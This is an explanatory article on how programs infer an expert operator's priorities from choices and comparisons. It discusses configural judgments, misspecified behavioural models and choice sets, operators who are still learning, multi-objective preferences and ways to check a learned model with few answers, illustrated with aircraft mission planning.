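How much people's behaviour varies can suggest which features on a long list matter. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies widely. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The paper's program compares the variation in each feature with simulations in which someone does or doesn't control that feature. It then tells the person which features are the ones whose importance is unclear and asks for demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's priorities significantly better than random requests did.

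### Judgments that depend on context

A program can have the right features but combine them wrongly. Psychologists call a judgment configural when the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. For example, an operator might treat a poor rest stop as equivalent to one flying hour on most missions, but to 12 when the crew has had a long duty day.

A weighted sum can miss this rule and still predict the operator's choices well. If crews were tired on five of the last 100 missions, a model that always counts a poor stop as one flying hour can get at least 95 choices right. In a busy week when half the crews are tired, the same model could be wrong on up to half the missions.

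Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, found this pattern in ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected in the 1950s. Thirteen staff psychologists and 16 trainees each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality test. Ganzach fitted this formula to each person's ratings:

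rating = weighted sum of the scores + *b* × scatter

Scatter measures how far apart a patient's scores are. Suppose two patients have the same weighted sum, but the first has two moderate scores and the second has one high and one low. If *b* is positive, the second patient gets the more severe rating, because the most worrying score counts extra.

The average *b* was positive in both groups but higher for the staff psychologists (0.162) than for the trainees (0.105), so the experts were more configural. The formula explained 58% of the variation in a typical person's ratings, but scatter contributed only one percentage point of that, so anyone who judged the model by its predictions would see little reason to include scatter.

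The experts were also no more accurate. Their ratings correlated 0.285 with the hospital's diagnoses, compared with 0.281 for the trainees. Meehl had expected skilled clinicians to beat a linear formula because their judgment was configural. These data can't show whether the experts were right to give extra weight to high scores, because the diagnoses were too hard to predict from the test. The clinicians' judgment may also not have been configural, since each score could have counted more steeply the higher it was, regardless of the other scores. Ganzach preferred the configural explanation because it was simpler.

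Results like these are a good reason to start with a weighted sum. Hammond's weighted sums also predicted clinicians' judgments of new patients well, and each exception added to the formula is another number to learn from a dozen answers. But a small average error doesn't guarantee a good final plan, because the formula can still be far off on a few missions, and a planner may choose exactly the plans that the formula overrates.

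A practical compromise is to ask the expert for exceptions, as LEAP does, and turn each one into a feature. Adding a feature can help a lot. In Tien and colleagues' hardest task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch, which meant touching the right spot, moving between touches and not pressing too hard. The program had all the necessary measurements but failed to learn how they combined, even from error-free comparisons. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added one feature for whether the robot had successfully scratched.

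### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

To learn from choices, a program also needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how priorities lead to choices, such as the logistic choice model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in this rule a program can tolerate if it has unlimited data. A program that assumes perfect choices can tolerate none. A program that uses the version of the logistic model for tasks with many steps still finds the best policy if the expert takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever the pattern of the remaining mistakes. To rank all the policies correctly, though, it can be wrong only about β, the sensitivity.

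That tolerance holds only if the program can rescale every weight. Suppose *a* is 3 and β is 0.5, so the operator picks plan 3 over plan 1 in 62% of choices. If β is wrongly set to 1, the program will estimate every weight at half its true value, which leaves their ratios correct. But if the weight on flying hours is also fixed at 1, the program can't halve it, and will estimate *a* at 2.5 from the same choices.

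Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a tiny error in the behavioural model can lead to a very different reward function. So can a tiny error in the discount rate, which sets how much less each later step counts.

If the model discounts future rewards at the wrong rate, there is no limit to the possible error. For example, a reward function might add 297 points when an aircraft reaches a certain base and subtract 300 when it leaves on the next step. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, the two cancel, and the base has no effect on the best policy. If the correct figure is 98%, visiting the base earns a bonus of 3 points. If the reward and the penalty were a thousand times larger, the bonus would be 3,000.

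This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate note that limiting the reward functions a program may consider could rule out some of these errors. A weighted sum of a few features of the whole plan, with no discounting, cannot include bonuses that cancel in this way. Their results are therefore a bigger concern for programs that infer priorities from long sequences of actions. Better behavioural models can help there. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments from 2021 in which a wrong model caused large errors and a less wrong model caused smaller ones.

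A program cannot learn both the operator's priorities and pattern of mistakes from the operator's choices alone. An operator who always picks the punctual plan might value punctuality and choose well, or value lateness and choose badly. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest joint explanation does not solve this problem. The program needs outside knowledge, such as the fact that nobody wants cargo to be late.

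An allowance for mistakes can also hide other faults in the model. In the example with tired crews, the five unusual choices look like a 5% error rate, so the program may treat them as mistakes and miss the operator's most important rule.

### Operators who are still learning

Most behavioural models treat the operator's skill as constant, but new operators improve. Suppose a new operator chooses plans with a tight connection on the first ten missions, then sees several loads miss their onward flights and chooses safer plans on the next 20. A program that pools all 30 choices finds a two-to-one preference for safer plans and, with a β of 0.5, estimates that they are better by only 1.4 flying hours. Using only the last 20 choices would give a much larger estimate.

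*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mathematically. In its model, a learner sees the reward for each action, while the program sees only the actions. The paper first assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. The program can then do almost as well as the learner by treating the latest action as the best one. However, no method guarantees that the program will learn how good the other actions are. For example, an operator who has settled on plan 3 may behave the same way whether plan 1 is slightly worse or far worse.

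The program can learn more if the operator's mistakes follow the logistic model and their estimates approach the truth. Options nearly as good as the best one then keep appearing in the log more often than poor ones, and the program can use these frequencies to infer how good each option is. These results come from proofs rather than tests with people, but they suggest caution about a new operator's log, which may show which plan to repeat without showing what trade-offs the operator would make on a different mission.

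### Options the operator never had

A choice is evidence about priorities only relative to the alternatives the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

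A log of approved missions can mislead a planner in the same way. If the operator approved plan 1 only because nobody had found plan 3, a program that assumes plan 3 was available will wrongly lower its estimate of *a*.

Freedman and colleagues simulated different versions of this error on small maps. The table shows how much worse the robot did, on average, than it would have with the correct list of options. A negative number means the wrong list happened to help.

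| Did the person have the best option? | Error in the program's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The last case is the most serious because the person's choice can be the worst option on the program's list. For example, an operator choosing between two bad plans might pick the one that is five hours late and takes 46 flying hours. If the program's list contains that plan and two that are both earlier and shorter, it will infer that the operator likes delays and long flights. If such preferences are ruled out in advance, no permitted weights will make the choice sensible, and this mismatch serves as a warning instead of leading to a false conclusion.

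Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a longer list of options when in doubt, since that makes the worst case less likely. Recording which plans appeared on the screen is better still. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid the problem because the program picks both plans, although the operator still has to look at both.

### When the objectives are unknown

The cases so far assume that the expert has a single utility function, even if the program gets its form wrong. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its expert judges plans on several objectives, such as speed and safety, with no fixed trade-off between them. When comparing two plans, the expert tells the program only whether the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable.

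With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first plan's advantages on each. In a simple version of the model, the four answers get these scores:

- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equal: 1
- incomparable: |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2

The probability of each answer is *e* raised to its score, divided by the total for all four.

| δ₁, δ₂ | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
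|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4, −4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 98% |

If the program offered only two buttons, the operator would have to choose arbitrarily in the second and third cases. The program would then treat a serious conflict between objectives as indifference.

The fourth answer makes the learning problem harder. Drago and colleagues proved that with any model that handles these cases sensibly, the fitting procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. They also assume that the number of objectives is known. Finding the smallest number that explains a set of comparisons is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. An operator can usually name the objectives, but the program still has to learn how each plan scores on them. Even then, it can only narrow the plans to those that no other plan beats on every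 objective, and someone has to choose among them.

### Checking the model with few answers

The standard check is to hold back some of the expert's comparisons, predict the answers with the model and count the errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of ten correct predictions in a row is (1 − *e*)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 26%, so even ten correct predictions out of ten only put a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the error rate. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 correct predictions in a row, which requires far more answers than most operators would want to give.

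The bound also applies only to comparisons like those in the test. The program that had no information about K could correctly predict any number of past choices between the short and long routes. Tien and colleagues' reward function for the spinning arm had passed a test of 1,770 held-back comparisons. A few comparisons from the next mission are therefore a better test than many from old ones. The program can also predict each answer during normal questioning, with no extra work for the operator. But it chooses those questions because the answers are hard to predict, so its score on them would not fairly estimate its accuracy elsewhere.

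When two explanations fit the past choices, the program should ask the operator to compare plans that the explanations rank differently. It could offer two on-time routes, one that takes 40 flying hours and stops at K and one that takes 43 and avoids it. Someone who only wants short flights prefers the first, while the operator in the example prefers the second. If the operator picks the route they prefer nine times in ten, one answer changes the odds between the explanations by a factor of nine, and two answers that favor the same explanation change them by a factor of 81.

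A "neither" button also helps, but the operator might press it because both plans are unacceptable, because they are equally good, or because they are impossible to compare. The first reason suggests a missing constraint or feature. To tell the other two apart, the program can cut half an hour of flying time from one plan and ask again. An operator who found the plans equally good should now prefer the improved one, while one who couldn't compare them will probably still be unable to choose.

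If the program is 95% sure of an answer and the operator picks the other plan, the program should prompt the operator for a reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of reasons on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for one task, picking up a cube, the larger cube was always red. An ordinary reward function predicted 98% of similar comparisons correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours.

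The researchers then added the reason "the cube is larger" and trained the program to attribute each choice to the part of the robot's behaviour that matched the reason. With a second task in the training data, accuracy after the swap rose to 82%. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, so a program may not need to ask for one every time. However, a computer generated all the choices and reasons, and each task had 1,000 comparisons. Real operators may give incomplete or mistaken reasons, so the program should test each reason with another comparison.

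Finally, the operator should review the plan the program selects. Searching for the highest score tends to expose errors that ordinary comparisons miss, and some, like the spinning arm, are obvious once someone looks at the result. The review should show details that the program doesn't score, such as the name of every stop. On the new mission, the operator would then see K on the route before the aircraft left. Approving that plan would not make the model reliable for later missions, where the search could find a different error.
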